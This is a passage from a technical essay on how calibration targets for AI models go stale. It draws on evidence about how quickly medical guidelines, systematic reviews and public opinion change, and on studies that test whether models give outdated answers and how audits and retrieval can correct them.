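In the NICE figures, the 60 recommendations that rested on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for the 1,074 that rested on committee consensus. Subject explains part of this gap, because 58 of the 60 concerned interventions, which tended to change early. But among interventions alone, the medians were still 205 days for quantitative evidence and 354 for consensus. This is probably because NICE had trial data mainly on questions that researchers were still studying, so new results kept arriving. A consensus recommendation may last only because nobody is running the study that would test it, so developers can't assume that a long-lived target is well supported.

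Outside a pandemic, guidelines last longer. Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 American guidelines by searching for new evidence and surveying clinical experts. They found that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and half were out of date after 5.8 years, as Martínez García, Arévalo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2012) report in *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*. McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that NICE's ordinary guidelines have a median life of 60 months.

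Those figures are for whole guidelines, and a guideline can count as out of date when only some of its recommendations are. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that 25 of 113 recommendations (22%) sampled from four Spanish guidelines potentially needed an update after about four to five years. A calibration target usually corresponds to one recommendation, so the guideline-level figures probably overstate how quickly ordinary medical targets go out of date.

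### From a median to a survival probability

To use the formula, a developer needs the survival probability at a particular age, and published studies often give only a median. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume a constant rate of change λ, so that a target has the same chance of changing every day. Then

S(t) = e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 ÷ median

For the NICE recommendations, this gives 0.693 ÷ 739, or about 0.0009 changes a day. McFarlane and colleagues also report the rate directly, as 954 updates and withdrawals over 616,293 days of observation, or about 0.0015 a day. The two figures would agree if the rate were constant. The table shows how badly each one fits.

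| Share of recommendations updated or withdrawn | Observed (days) | Constant rate of 0.0009 a day | Constant rate of 0.0015 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 332 | 307 | 186 |
| 50% | 739 | 739 | 448 |
| 75% | 781 | 1,478 | 897 |

A quarter of the recommendations ended between day 739 and day 781, a span of six weeks. NICE probably withdrew or merged many of them in batches. A target based on this guidance would have had a 50% chance of still holding at 739 days and a 25% chance at 781 days. A constant rate fitted to the median gives 48% at 781 days.

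Shekelle's results depart from a constant rate even more. If 10% of guidelines go out of date in 3.6 years at a constant rate, half should be out of date after about 24 years. Half were out of date after only 5.8 years, so the rate was low at first and then rose quickly. With only 17 guidelines the curve is uncertain, but the difference is too large to ignore. Where a study publishes its survival curve, a developer should read the probability off the curve at the target's age.

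If a target is based on a NICE drug recommendation and was collected 335 days ago, the median life for that group, there is a 0.5 chance that NICE has since changed the recommendation. If a change moves the right probability by 0.4, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that every update reflects a change of belief.

### How many updates reflect a change of belief

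McFarlane and colleagues class 791 of the 954 changes as major and 163 as minor, with the minor ones including repaired links and clearer phrasing. A major change does not always mean that NICE changed its mind, because the category includes withdrawals, recommendations that NICE moved into another guideline, and new evidence reviews that left the wording as it was. As with the advice on masks, NICE could withdraw advice on running a hospital service once the emergency had eased, without any change of belief.

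The study doesn't count how many updates reversed or weakened a recommendation. If one in five did, the chance of a real change in the drug example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the expected loss falls from 0.08 to 0.016. One in five is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

NICE's ordinary guidelines give some idea of the right proportion. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) compared nine updated guidelines with the originals, which were a median of 7.2 years older. Of 1,106 original recommendations, NICE had replaced 78 (7%) after reviewing the evidence, deleted 124 and made small amendments to 94. It recorded a reason for 33 of the replacements, citing new evidence for 21 and writing style for 11. If all 78 followed the same pattern, new evidence led NICE to replace about 50 recommendations, or 4% to 5% of the total, in seven years.

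That low figure doesn't prove stability, because NICE did not review the evidence for 783 of the original recommendations (71%) when it updated the guidelines. Of the 105 that it reviewed and either replaced or kept, it replaced about three-quarters, although it presumably chose to review areas where it expected changes. A recommendation can go unrevised for years because the evidence is stable or because nobody has checked it, and its publication date doesn't show which.

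### Evidence ratings and medical reversals

Graded-evidence targets depend on systematic reviews, whose numbers change much more often than their conclusions. Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010), in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, examined 101 updated Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. The median time to the first update was 3.3 years. New trials had appeared for 76 reviews. The main result changed in 54 of these, with a median change in effect size of 18%. The reviewers changed their conclusions in only two. A confidence rating would probably have stayed the same through most of these updates, although extra trials can raise a rating without changing the direction of a result.

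Those two reviews were also updated soonest of the 54, after 1.1 and 1.6 years. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that large changes come late. Jaidee and colleagues also cite Shojania and colleagues' analysis of a broader sample of reviews, in which 15% showed signs of needing an update within one year, 23% within two, and half within 5.5. A constant rate would predict 12% within one year and 22% within two, so it is a fair approximation for these reviews.

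Trials occasionally overturn a medical practice, and these changes matter most in the cost formula. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted a reversal when a trial found an established practice no better than an older or lesser alternative. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed in this sense, so the more useful rate is the one among the 1,644 trials of established practices, about 24%.

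One of them concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more adverse events. A target taken from the guidelines a month before these results would have been badly wrong once they were published.

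The 24% is not the chance that a given medical belief will turn out to be wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, were inconclusive on 109, and did not exist for the other 78. The study also gives no yearly rate of reversal, because nobody counted the established practices that went untested. It does support setting d to allow for a complete reversal when a large trial of an established practice is under way.

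### How fast public opinion moves

Aggregate public opinion is more stable than its reputation suggests. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, collected American poll questions on policy asked between 1935 and the late 1980s. Of the 1,128 questions that pollsters repeated, 58% never showed a change of 6 percentage points or more. Among the 556 changes that did reach that size, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% were 20 points or more. Opinion moved rapidly back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to detect such movement.

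Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects to the 6-point threshold because it ignores the polls' sample sizes, and smaller changes can be statistically significant. Such changes matter for whether opinion moved at all, but hardly for calibration, since even a 6-point change adds a Brier loss of only 0.0036. *The Rational Public?*, which covers Canadian polling from 1941 to 2001, finds opinion there about as stable as in the United States.

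Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, analyzed 137 trends from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. The trends covered an average of 15 years, and about a third showed no significant change. Where opinion followed a steady trend, it moved by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year, and only 6% of those trends moved faster than 2.5 points a year. At 1.1 points a year, a ten-year-old target is off by 11 points, for a loss of about 0.012.

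Smith searched about 2,600 intervals between surveys for exceptionally large changes, of at least 10 points in one year or 15 points in two, and found 36. Confidence in the military rose by 27 points between 1990 and 1991, around the Gulf War, and confidence in the executive branch fell by 16 points during the Watergate scandal. Events like these explain 14 of the 36 changes. Another 10 resulted from the survey itself, mostly from changes in question order. A developer who sees a sudden jump in a public-opinion target should therefore check the questionnaire before retraining the model.

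Most of these polls asked what people wanted the government to do or how they felt about institutions. Most people don't have settled beliefs about a new virus, so their answers about it may well change faster than their views on defense spending. The long-run averages are a reasonable guide for familiar topics, but they are probably too low for a claim that most people first heard about last month.

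### Which period's opinions a model reproduces

Research on survey training has not yet tested whether a model trained on enough surveys learns how opinion moves and stays accurate as it changes. Suh and colleagues built their dataset, SubPOP, mainly from numbered rounds, or waves, of a Pew Research Center panel survey. They trained on waves 61 to 132 and tested on 14 others, 12 from before wave 61 and two from within the training range. They also tested on questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which falls within the same period. The large improvement they report is therefore evidence that the models can predict answers to new questions, mostly from earlier surveys. It gives little evidence about surveys taken after training, and Suh and colleagues list changing opinion as an open problem.

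Their results for individual waves are weak evidence of drift. Before training, the smaller Llama model's error was about 0.17 on both the 12 earlier waves and the two inside the training range. After training, it averaged 0.10 on the earlier waves and 0.09 on the other two. Drift would produce a difference in that direction, but so would familiar subject matter, since one of the two waves was a survey of global attitudes and the training data included later surveys in the same series. To test for drift properly, researchers would need to train a model on the waves up to some date and then ask later respondents the same questions.

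The training method also encourages the model to blend survey results from different dates. A SubPOP prompt names a group and a question but no date. Suppose 40% of a group agrees with a statement in one survey wave and 60% in a later one, and the dataset includes both. The training loss is lowest when the model predicts 50%, the average of the two.

General-purpose models may do something similar with their training text. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 Pew survey. They say it is unclear whether such models reproduce the opinions of one period or a mixture of several.

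Two studies have compared models with successive rounds of the World Values Survey, a survey about religion, authority and other values that has been repeated in many countries for several decades. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent round best, in an analysis of five countries that they already represented well. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four newer models on 40 countries and found that they also matched the most recent round best on average, but were often closer to an older round for individual countries. When the prompt gave no year, the closest round was on average 7.0 years older than the latest survey for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.0 years for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 4.5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

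Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference. The models also understated change. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median model estimate captured 45% to 68% of the real movement, depending on the model. In the six countries that had reversed direction, the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 country-model combinations.

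These results don't show whether models reproduce opinions from an earlier date or an average of opinions over time. If a country's values moved in a straight line from 2000 to 2020, the average over the whole period would look like the opinion of 2010. Countries whose values reversed direction could separate the two explanations, because an average of the whole path would often lie away from every point on it. Daryani and colleagues did not run that comparison. Either way, a developer who asks a model to simulate a survey and stores the answer as a public-opinion target may start with a target that is already five years out of date.

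### Comparing the five types

The table collects these measurements. The entries for expert opinion are mostly inferred, because it is hard to find long-running surveys in which the same kind of expert assesses the same factual claim.

| Target | How often it changes | Size and suddenness | Lag behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Never, once the question has resolved | None | The wait for the outcome, which may never come |
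| Graded evidence | Half of reviews show signs of needing an update within 5.5 years, but few change their conclusions | Steps between ratings | Until the next review, often years |
| Expert opinion | No good long-run data | Probably gradual, as experts change their minds at different times | Probably short, but varies by profession |
| Official guidance | Median life of 2 years for COVID-19 recommendations and about 5 for ordinary guidelines, counting edits | Jumps, sometimes complete reversals | From weeks to years |
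| Public opinion | Most policy questions barely move | About 1 point a year, with rare jumps of 10 points or more | Unknown, and may depend on guidance and the news |

Official-guidance targets are often expert-opinion targets too, but they change only when a committee publishes new guidance. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review of 76 documents, classes 46% of their recommendations as based on expert opinion and only 14% as having the highest level of evidence. Most of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations were also based on committee consensus.

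Official guidance is not necessarily the type of target most likely to go stale, even though it can reverse overnight and half of all drug recommendations in the NICE data changed within a year. Many of those changes were edits or withdrawals. A high revision rate can also be a good sign, because a body that never revised its guidance would have a perfect survival record but leave its errors in place longest. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a COVID-19 update after its staff had identified a reason for one, whereas its ordinary guidelines went about seven years between versions.

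An invented example shows how much lag matters. Suppose new evidence raises the right probability for a claim from 0.2 to 0.9 on a single day, and a developer collects new targets monthly for the next two years. Expert opinion rises steadily to 0.9 over the first year. The evidence rating moves to 0.6 after six months and to 0.9 after eighteen. Official guidance stays at 0.2 for a year and then jumps to 0.9. Public opinion stays at 0.2 until the guidance changes, then rises steadily to 0.9 over the second year.

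| Source of the monthly target | Average added Brier loss over two years |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.08 |
| Graded evidence | 0.17 |
| Official guidance | 0.25 |
| Public opinion | 0.33 |

Public opinion has the highest loss here because it starts to move last, even though it never jumps. Expert opinion has a low loss because squared error shrinks quickly as a gap closes. A source that moves steadily over a year has a third of the loss of one that stays still until the end of the year and then jumps.

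The ranking assumes that the public follows the guidance, and the evidence for this is mixed. Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators in the news were associated with very large changes in public opinion. *It's complicated* notes that American mask use also rose after the CDC reversed its guidance in April 2020. But people can wear masks without believing that they work. *Heterogeneous impact of mask mandates on U.S. masking behavior* estimates that the share of people who reported wearing masks in grocery stores rose from 74% to 84% around the time mandates began. It estimates that the mandates raised mask wearing with family and friends by only about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily be zero. If the public forms its view directly from the evidence, its opinion could change before the guidance does.

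The example also assumes that the developer keeps collecting targets. If the developer stores 0.2 on the first day and never updates it, the loss against the evidence is 0.49 from then on, regardless of where the 0.2 came from. The type of target mainly determines how much a refresh helps. Outcome targets avoid the problem, but most contested claims don't have them.

The subject of a claim is probably a better guide to what to check first than the type of target. NICE's drug recommendations for COVID-19 had a median life of 11 months, compared with five years for its ordinary guidelines, although both are official guidance. The speed at which public opinion changes varies just as widely, from about a point a year on most trends to 27 points in the year of a war. The most urgent targets are those where a large trial still under way could reverse the answer. Among these, a developer should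 start with any whose source is slow to revise, and should compare them with the new evidence itself, since the latest guidance may still give the old answer.

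## Checking whether a trained model's targets have gone stale

Developers can use survival estimates to decide which claims to check first, but finding out whether a particular model still gives the old answer requires testing it. The easiest test works poorly. It uses the model's own uncertainty, in the hope that the model is less sure of claims that have changed since its training.

### Why the model's uncertainty gives little warning

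Checking calibration targets is partly circular, because the 20% probability that a model learned to assign to the mask claim is both its measure of uncertainty and the figure that needs checking.

A model's uncertainty is also a weak guide to whether its answers are outdated on simpler questions. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models about facts that change from time to time, such as who coaches a football club. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation and high when it spreads it over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented names, but the correct and outdated answers overlapped heavily. A screen that flagged only high-entropy answers missed 55% of the outdated ones, and 31% of the outdated answers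 had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

The model probably learned the old answer and recalls it much as it recalls a current one. Repeating the question doesn't show that the answer is outdated, because the model tends to give the same answer every time. Methods that treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign of reliability will therefore rate the outdated answer as reliable.

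A model's confidence may still help identify the kinds of claim that can change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) compared facts that can change, such as who is president of a country, with facts that cannot, and found differences in confidence between the two groups in all six models tested. A developer could use such differences to decide what to recheck, but they don't show which facts have changed.

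### Looking for outdated facts inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues then looked for a better signal in the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. Their dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, team coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. Wikidata, a public database, lists when each person or owner took over and left, so the researchers could work out which facts had changed since each model's training cutoff. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him.

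The researchers trained a linear probe for each model, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to predict whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts not used in training. Methods that rely on uncertainty, or on internal signs that an answer is wrong, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to guessing.

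A probe could reach a high score just by using the year in the question, since a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2015. Elbadry and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. The restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average, and the range of 0.83 to 0.95 already includes that reduction.

They also compared models with different cutoffs, using facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. Both models received the same question. Across twelve pairs of models, the chance that the older model got the higher score was between 97.5% and 99.8%, so the score cannot depend on the question alone. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the probes rather than from what the models had learned.

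The probe cannot be detecting the change itself, because the model's training data ended before the change happened. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the signal as competition between several possible answers during recall. If they are right, the probe may partly be picking out posts whose holders change often, which would still help in deciding what to recheck.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for consensus drift. Every question in the dataset has one right answer at a time, which changes on a particular day, but expert acceptance of a claim might rise from 20% to 40% over one year and to 90% over the next. Elbadry and colleagues list evolving scientific consensus and contested facts among the cases that need new ways of testing. A developer would also need access to the model's internals and a set of claims already labeled as changed or unchanged, so a probe could extend a manual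 check but not replace it.

### Changed guidelines and changed opinions

Medical guidelines are closer to the targets in question because they record what an expert body recommended on a known date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark built from successive versions of guidelines by the same organization on the same topic. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two recommendations found in neither version, and "I don't know".

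GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 17% of the time. GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, chose them 71% and 15% of the time. When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it was the outdated one in 84% of cases. Choosing at random among the three wrong recommendations would give 33%. Most of these errors probably reflect old knowledge, although a recommendation that was once official may also look more plausible than one written as a distractor.

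The "I don't know" option also suggests that a model's uncertainty does little to separate outdated answers from current ones. GPT-4o chose it for 37% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 never did. But among the answers that matched either version of the guideline, 14% of GPT-4o's were outdated, compared with 19% of GPT-4.1's. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but GPT-4o's caution seems to have reduced its current answers by almost as large a share as its outdated ones.

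Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined roughly steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data because other writers have had less time to cite it. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found such a pattern in Dolma, an open collection of training text, where the titles of more recent Cochrane reviews tended to appear less often. A target can therefore be stale even if expert opinion changed before the cutoff, so an audit should include claims that changed in the few years before it.

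The lack of a drop also means that models correctly answered many questions about guidelines issued after their training. They may have learned the answers from trials published before the guidelines or picked up clues from how the questions were written, so a good score on recent guidance doesn't prove that a model has learned the guidance.

Models were much worse at recalling past guidance. When the question named the year of the older guideline, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current one. In a separate test, researchers asked whether a recommendation agreed with the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. A developer who didn't record an old target therefore can't recover it by asking the model what experts used to recommend.

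Search tools did not consistently improve the models' answers about current guidance. In this comparison, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of these questions correctly on its own, 85.3% with a set of tools called ToolUniverse, and 76.6% with Biomni, a biomedical research agent. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about one percentage point with one of these and fell by about one with the other. Search helped more with past guidance, adding between 2 and 14 points. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the search had found the right guideline along with web pages that conflicted with it. Models must also apply the guidelines they find. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, and the best fully applied only 77.9% of the revisions it was shown.

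The closest test on opinion is *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026). It contains 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair from the same question asked in the same country in two different years. Six models estimated the answers for both years, from prompts that differed only in the year. Where opinion had clearly changed, a good model's estimate for each year should be closer to that year's survey than to the other year's. This happened in only 9% to 15% of pairs. In 80% to 87%, both estimates were closer to the same survey, so the model was estimating much the same opinion for both years. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the best match less than half the time.

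Another reason not to use a model's own estimate of opinion as a new target is that the estimate can be wrong, and web access may not fix this. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine model setups with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. All nine overestimated how favorably voters saw Kamala Harris, and those with internet access were not consistently more accurate.

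### How fresh labels exposed drift in vaccine classifiers

Müller and Salathé (2020) used repeated human labeling in an older study, *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*. They collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination between July 2017 and October 2020, and annotators labeled 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. At the time, researchers often trained a classifier once on labels like these and used it to follow public opinion for months or years.

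Müller and Salathé imitated this practice with sliding training windows. They divided the labeled tweets into 90-day periods, trained a classifier on 360 days of tweets, and tested it on the last period in that window and on every later one. They then moved the window forward 90 days and repeated the process. This let them compare classifiers of different ages on the same new tweets.

The earliest classifier soon lost 5% to 10% of its initial score, recovered by autumn 2019, and then fell to about 20% below its starting point in early 2020. A developer who tested it in autumn 2019 would have found nothing wrong, though its largest drop came a few months later. Most of the loss came from tweets that were negative about vaccines, the group that public health officials most needed to follow, so an overall score would also have understated the problem for those tweets.

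The researchers then compared two classifiers, one trained in August 2018 and never updated, the other retrained every 90 days. Both produced a weekly sentiment score on a scale from −1 to 1. The updated classifier showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and further in 2020. The old one did not detect the decline, and by the end its score was 0.3 points higher than the updated one's. These figures are for FastText, a simple text classifier. The error was similar but smaller for BERT, an early language model.

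Müller and Salathé describe their classifiers as mediocre, so the exact size of the decline in sentiment is uncertain. The drift they found also differs from a stale calibration target, where the right answer to the same question changes. A tweet that annotators labeled as negative in 2018 was probably still negative in 2020, but people had started to write about vaccines in new ways. Similar methods can detect both problems, and Müller and Salathé conclude that some new human labeling seems unavoidable.

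### An audit against two dates

The same approach can work for calibration targets. A developer keeps the original targets, collects expert opinion again on a sample of the claims, and scores the model against both sets.

Before checking whether targets have gone stale, a developer needs a record of each target's date and source, the exact wording of the claim, and the number and type of people asked. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, argue for dating every item in a dataset, because pooling items from different times can hide a trend. In their COVID-19 misinformation dataset, they divide tweets by month and also start a new period whenever one day's tweets differ enough from the previous day's. A developer could similarly recheck targets sooner when a subject is changing quickly.

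The record should include the full spread of answers, because an audit that stores only the most common answer can miss a shift in opinion. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

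When collecting expert opinion again, the developer should use the same wording and the same kind of panel, since a change in either can look like consensus drift. At least some of the claims should be chosen at random. The developer can add claims that seem likely to have changed, but should report them separately, because including them would make the whole set of targets look more outdated than it is.

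Scoring the model against expert opinion from both dates shows which opinion it matches more closely. Suppose expert acceptance of a claim has risen from 0.2 to 0.7. A model that still outputs 0.2 has a Brier loss of 0 against the old target and 0.25 against the new one, so its target is stale. A model that outputs 0.6 has losses of 0.16 and 0.01, so it has already picked up most of the change from other training data. The more current model would look worse if both were scored only against the old target.

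This kind of error affects existing benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the stored answers in five popular tests of factual knowledge and found that 24% to 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini gave up-to-date answers that counted as wrong under the old answer keys on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

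Vladika and colleagues ran a version of the two-date test on medical evidence. They collected 512 questions on which a Cochrane review had changed its conclusion, and scored eight models against both the previous verdict and the latest one. Between 32% and 41% of the models' answers matched the previous verdict, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information) would match it about 33% of the time. Comparing the two dates is more useful. Llama 3.3 matched the latest verdicts clearly better than the previous ones, while GPT-4o and four other models did somewhat better on the previous ones. Asking the models for probabilities would have given more detail, particularly because the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict.

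### Why moved items need their own line

Suppose a developer audits 200 claims and finds that opinion has moved by 0.5 on 20 of them and stayed the same on the other 180. The model still repeats all its old targets.

| Claims | Average loss against old targets | Average loss against new targets |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0 | 0.025 |
| The 180 that did not move | 0 | 0 |
| The 20 that moved | 0 | 0.25 |

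Each of the 20 moved claims adds a loss of 0.5², or 0.25, so the average over all 200 claims is 20 × 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.025. A model that was off by about 0.16 on every claim would have the same average, and a developer might reasonably accept that. But the audited model is exactly right on 180 claims and off by 0.5 on the other 20, and its accuracy on the 180 doesn't help a user who asks about one of the 20. The audit should therefore report how many claims moved, how far they moved and the model's average loss on them, next to the overall average.

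Survey noise makes the overall average even harder to interpret. If a developer asks 50 experts about a claim and half accept it, the result has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even if opinion hasn't changed, the expected squared difference between two such surveys is about 0.01, so a model that repeats the old survey's results would show about that much average loss against the new one. The overall average of 0.025 in the example is only 2.5 times that, while the 0.25 on the moved claims is 25 times as large. With surveys of this size, a developer should probably repeat the survey before treating any change of less than about 20 points as real.

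Detecting that some targets have moved requires checking fewer claims than finding every target that has moved. If 10% of targets have moved, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. It would include about three on average, enough to justify a wider check but too few to estimate the typical loss. If only 2% have moved, the same sample has a 45% chance of including at least one, so finding none would be weak evidence that the targets are current.

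Search software could check the remaining claims first, but a person would have to confirm what it flags. Jiang and colleagues used an automated search to find current answers, and human reviewers judged about 90% of the answers they checked to be accurate. Suppose similar software misjudged 10% of the moved claims and 10% of the unmoved claims among the 200 in the example. It would correctly flag 18 of the 20 that had moved and wrongly flag 18 of the 180 that had not, so half of its warnings would be false.

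The developer should also keep the claims on which expert consensus has not shifted and test them again after any repair, because further training on the claims where it has shifted can change the model's confidence in other claims.

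## Using retrieval to supply current opinion

Once an audit has found stale targets, the quickest repair is retrieval, which gives the model documents found when a question is asked. The developer doesn't change the model, but usually connects it to a search engine. A model trained in March 2020 could then read the mask advice of June 2021 before answering.

Suppose someone asks that model in June 2021 whether wearing a mask in public slows the spread of the virus. The model has to detect that its stored answer may be out of date and run a search. The search has to find current sources, and the model has to give them more weight than what it learned in training and older pages, many of which are still online. Finally, it has to change its stated confidence along with its answer, so that it doesn't report the new advice correctly while still putting the chance that masks help at 20%.

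If each of the four steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A system that searches on every question avoids the first step but uses more time and money, and it can still fail at any of the other three.

### Searching for the IPCC's confidence levels

The most impressive result for retrieval comes from ClimateX, a dataset of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment report. In the report, each sentence is followed by a confidence level in parentheses, which IPCC authors choose based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* removed the level from 300 of the sentences and asked models to supply it from four options: low, medium, high and very high.

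Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, was right 48.7% of the time from memory and 89.3% with web search. The lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Random guessing would score 25%, and three college-educated people with no climate expertise scored 36.2%.

The researchers trained a much smaller model, a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, on the remaining ClimateX sentences. It reached 53.7%, higher than any of the large models that worked from memory. It is unlikely to have known more climate science than Gemini, so it presumably learned which confidence level the IPCC tends to give each kind of sentence. Instead of labeling the sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that chose a level from words such as "very likely" or "suggest". The program had no knowledge of the climate but was right 40.7% of the time, which supports this explanation.

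Longer reasoning did not substitute for search. The researchers varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before answering. Accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident at first. Its average confidence rose from 6% above the IPCC's with no reasoning to 21% above it at 384 tokens.

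The researchers conclude that more reasoning consistently impairs calibration, but the accuracy figures don't support a claim that strong. With 300 sentences, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and accuracy was as high with the largest reasoning budget as with none. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model can work out the experts' confidence just by thinking longer.

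### Lookup or judgement

Search may have improved the results by returning the answers themselves. The researchers took the test sentences word for word from published IPCC reports, where the confidence level comes straight after the sentence. They interpret the gain as evidence that models can judge scientific claims well once they have the right passages, but they do not mention blocking the IPCC reports or counting how often the search found the original sentence.

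A short calculation shows how much lookup could explain. Suppose the search finds the labeled sentence for a share f of the statements, and the model does no better than before on the rest. If its accuracy without search is a, its accuracy with search is

f + (1 − f) × a

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 0.487 without search and 0.893 with it. Finding the labeled sentence for about 79% of questions, and answering those correctly, would explain the whole gain. The figure is also 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two figures would match if both models used the same search engine and it found the same sentences, although good evidence might also have helped both models about equally. The test probably measures how well the models look up the labeled sentence more than how well they judge evidence.

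Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models to predict scientific advances with no search, with search limited to material from before a cutoff date, and with unrestricted search. The limited search cannot return the announcement of an advance made after the cutoff, so it can show whether earlier evidence helps models that cannot look up the answer. It improved the forecasts, but large errors remained. A similar version of ClimateX would let models search climate studies while blocking the IPCC reports and any page that quotes them.

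If a user wants to know how confident the IPCC is in a claim and the IPCC has published a rating, the model should look it up and repeat it. But most contested claims have no published rating. A search about masks in spring 2020 would have found advice and news articles but no probabilities. A published rating is also only as current as its report, and the ClimateX sentences come from reports of 2021 and 2022. Each sentence had only one rating, so ClimateX did not test how models choose between an old rating and a new one.

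### Applying a revision the model has been given

ChronoEvo, a benchmark Zeng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tests that choice without requiring the model to search. Its 1,709 items are medical recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. The model receives the old recommendation with its year and passages from the new guideline, and has to write the current recommendation.

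GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the direction of the change (recognized the revision), was consistent with the new guidance (was clinically correct) and included every clinically important part of the revision (fully incorporated it). GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, recognized 98.0% of the revisions, was clinically correct on 91.6% and fully incorporated 77.9%. The open models recognized 87% to 94% and fully incorporated 51% to 68%. Within a family, larger models generally did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognizing a revision and fully incorporating it hardly narrowed.

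Two physicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to see how often the omissions were more than minor. They judged 144 answers incomplete, and 61 of those clinically incorrect.

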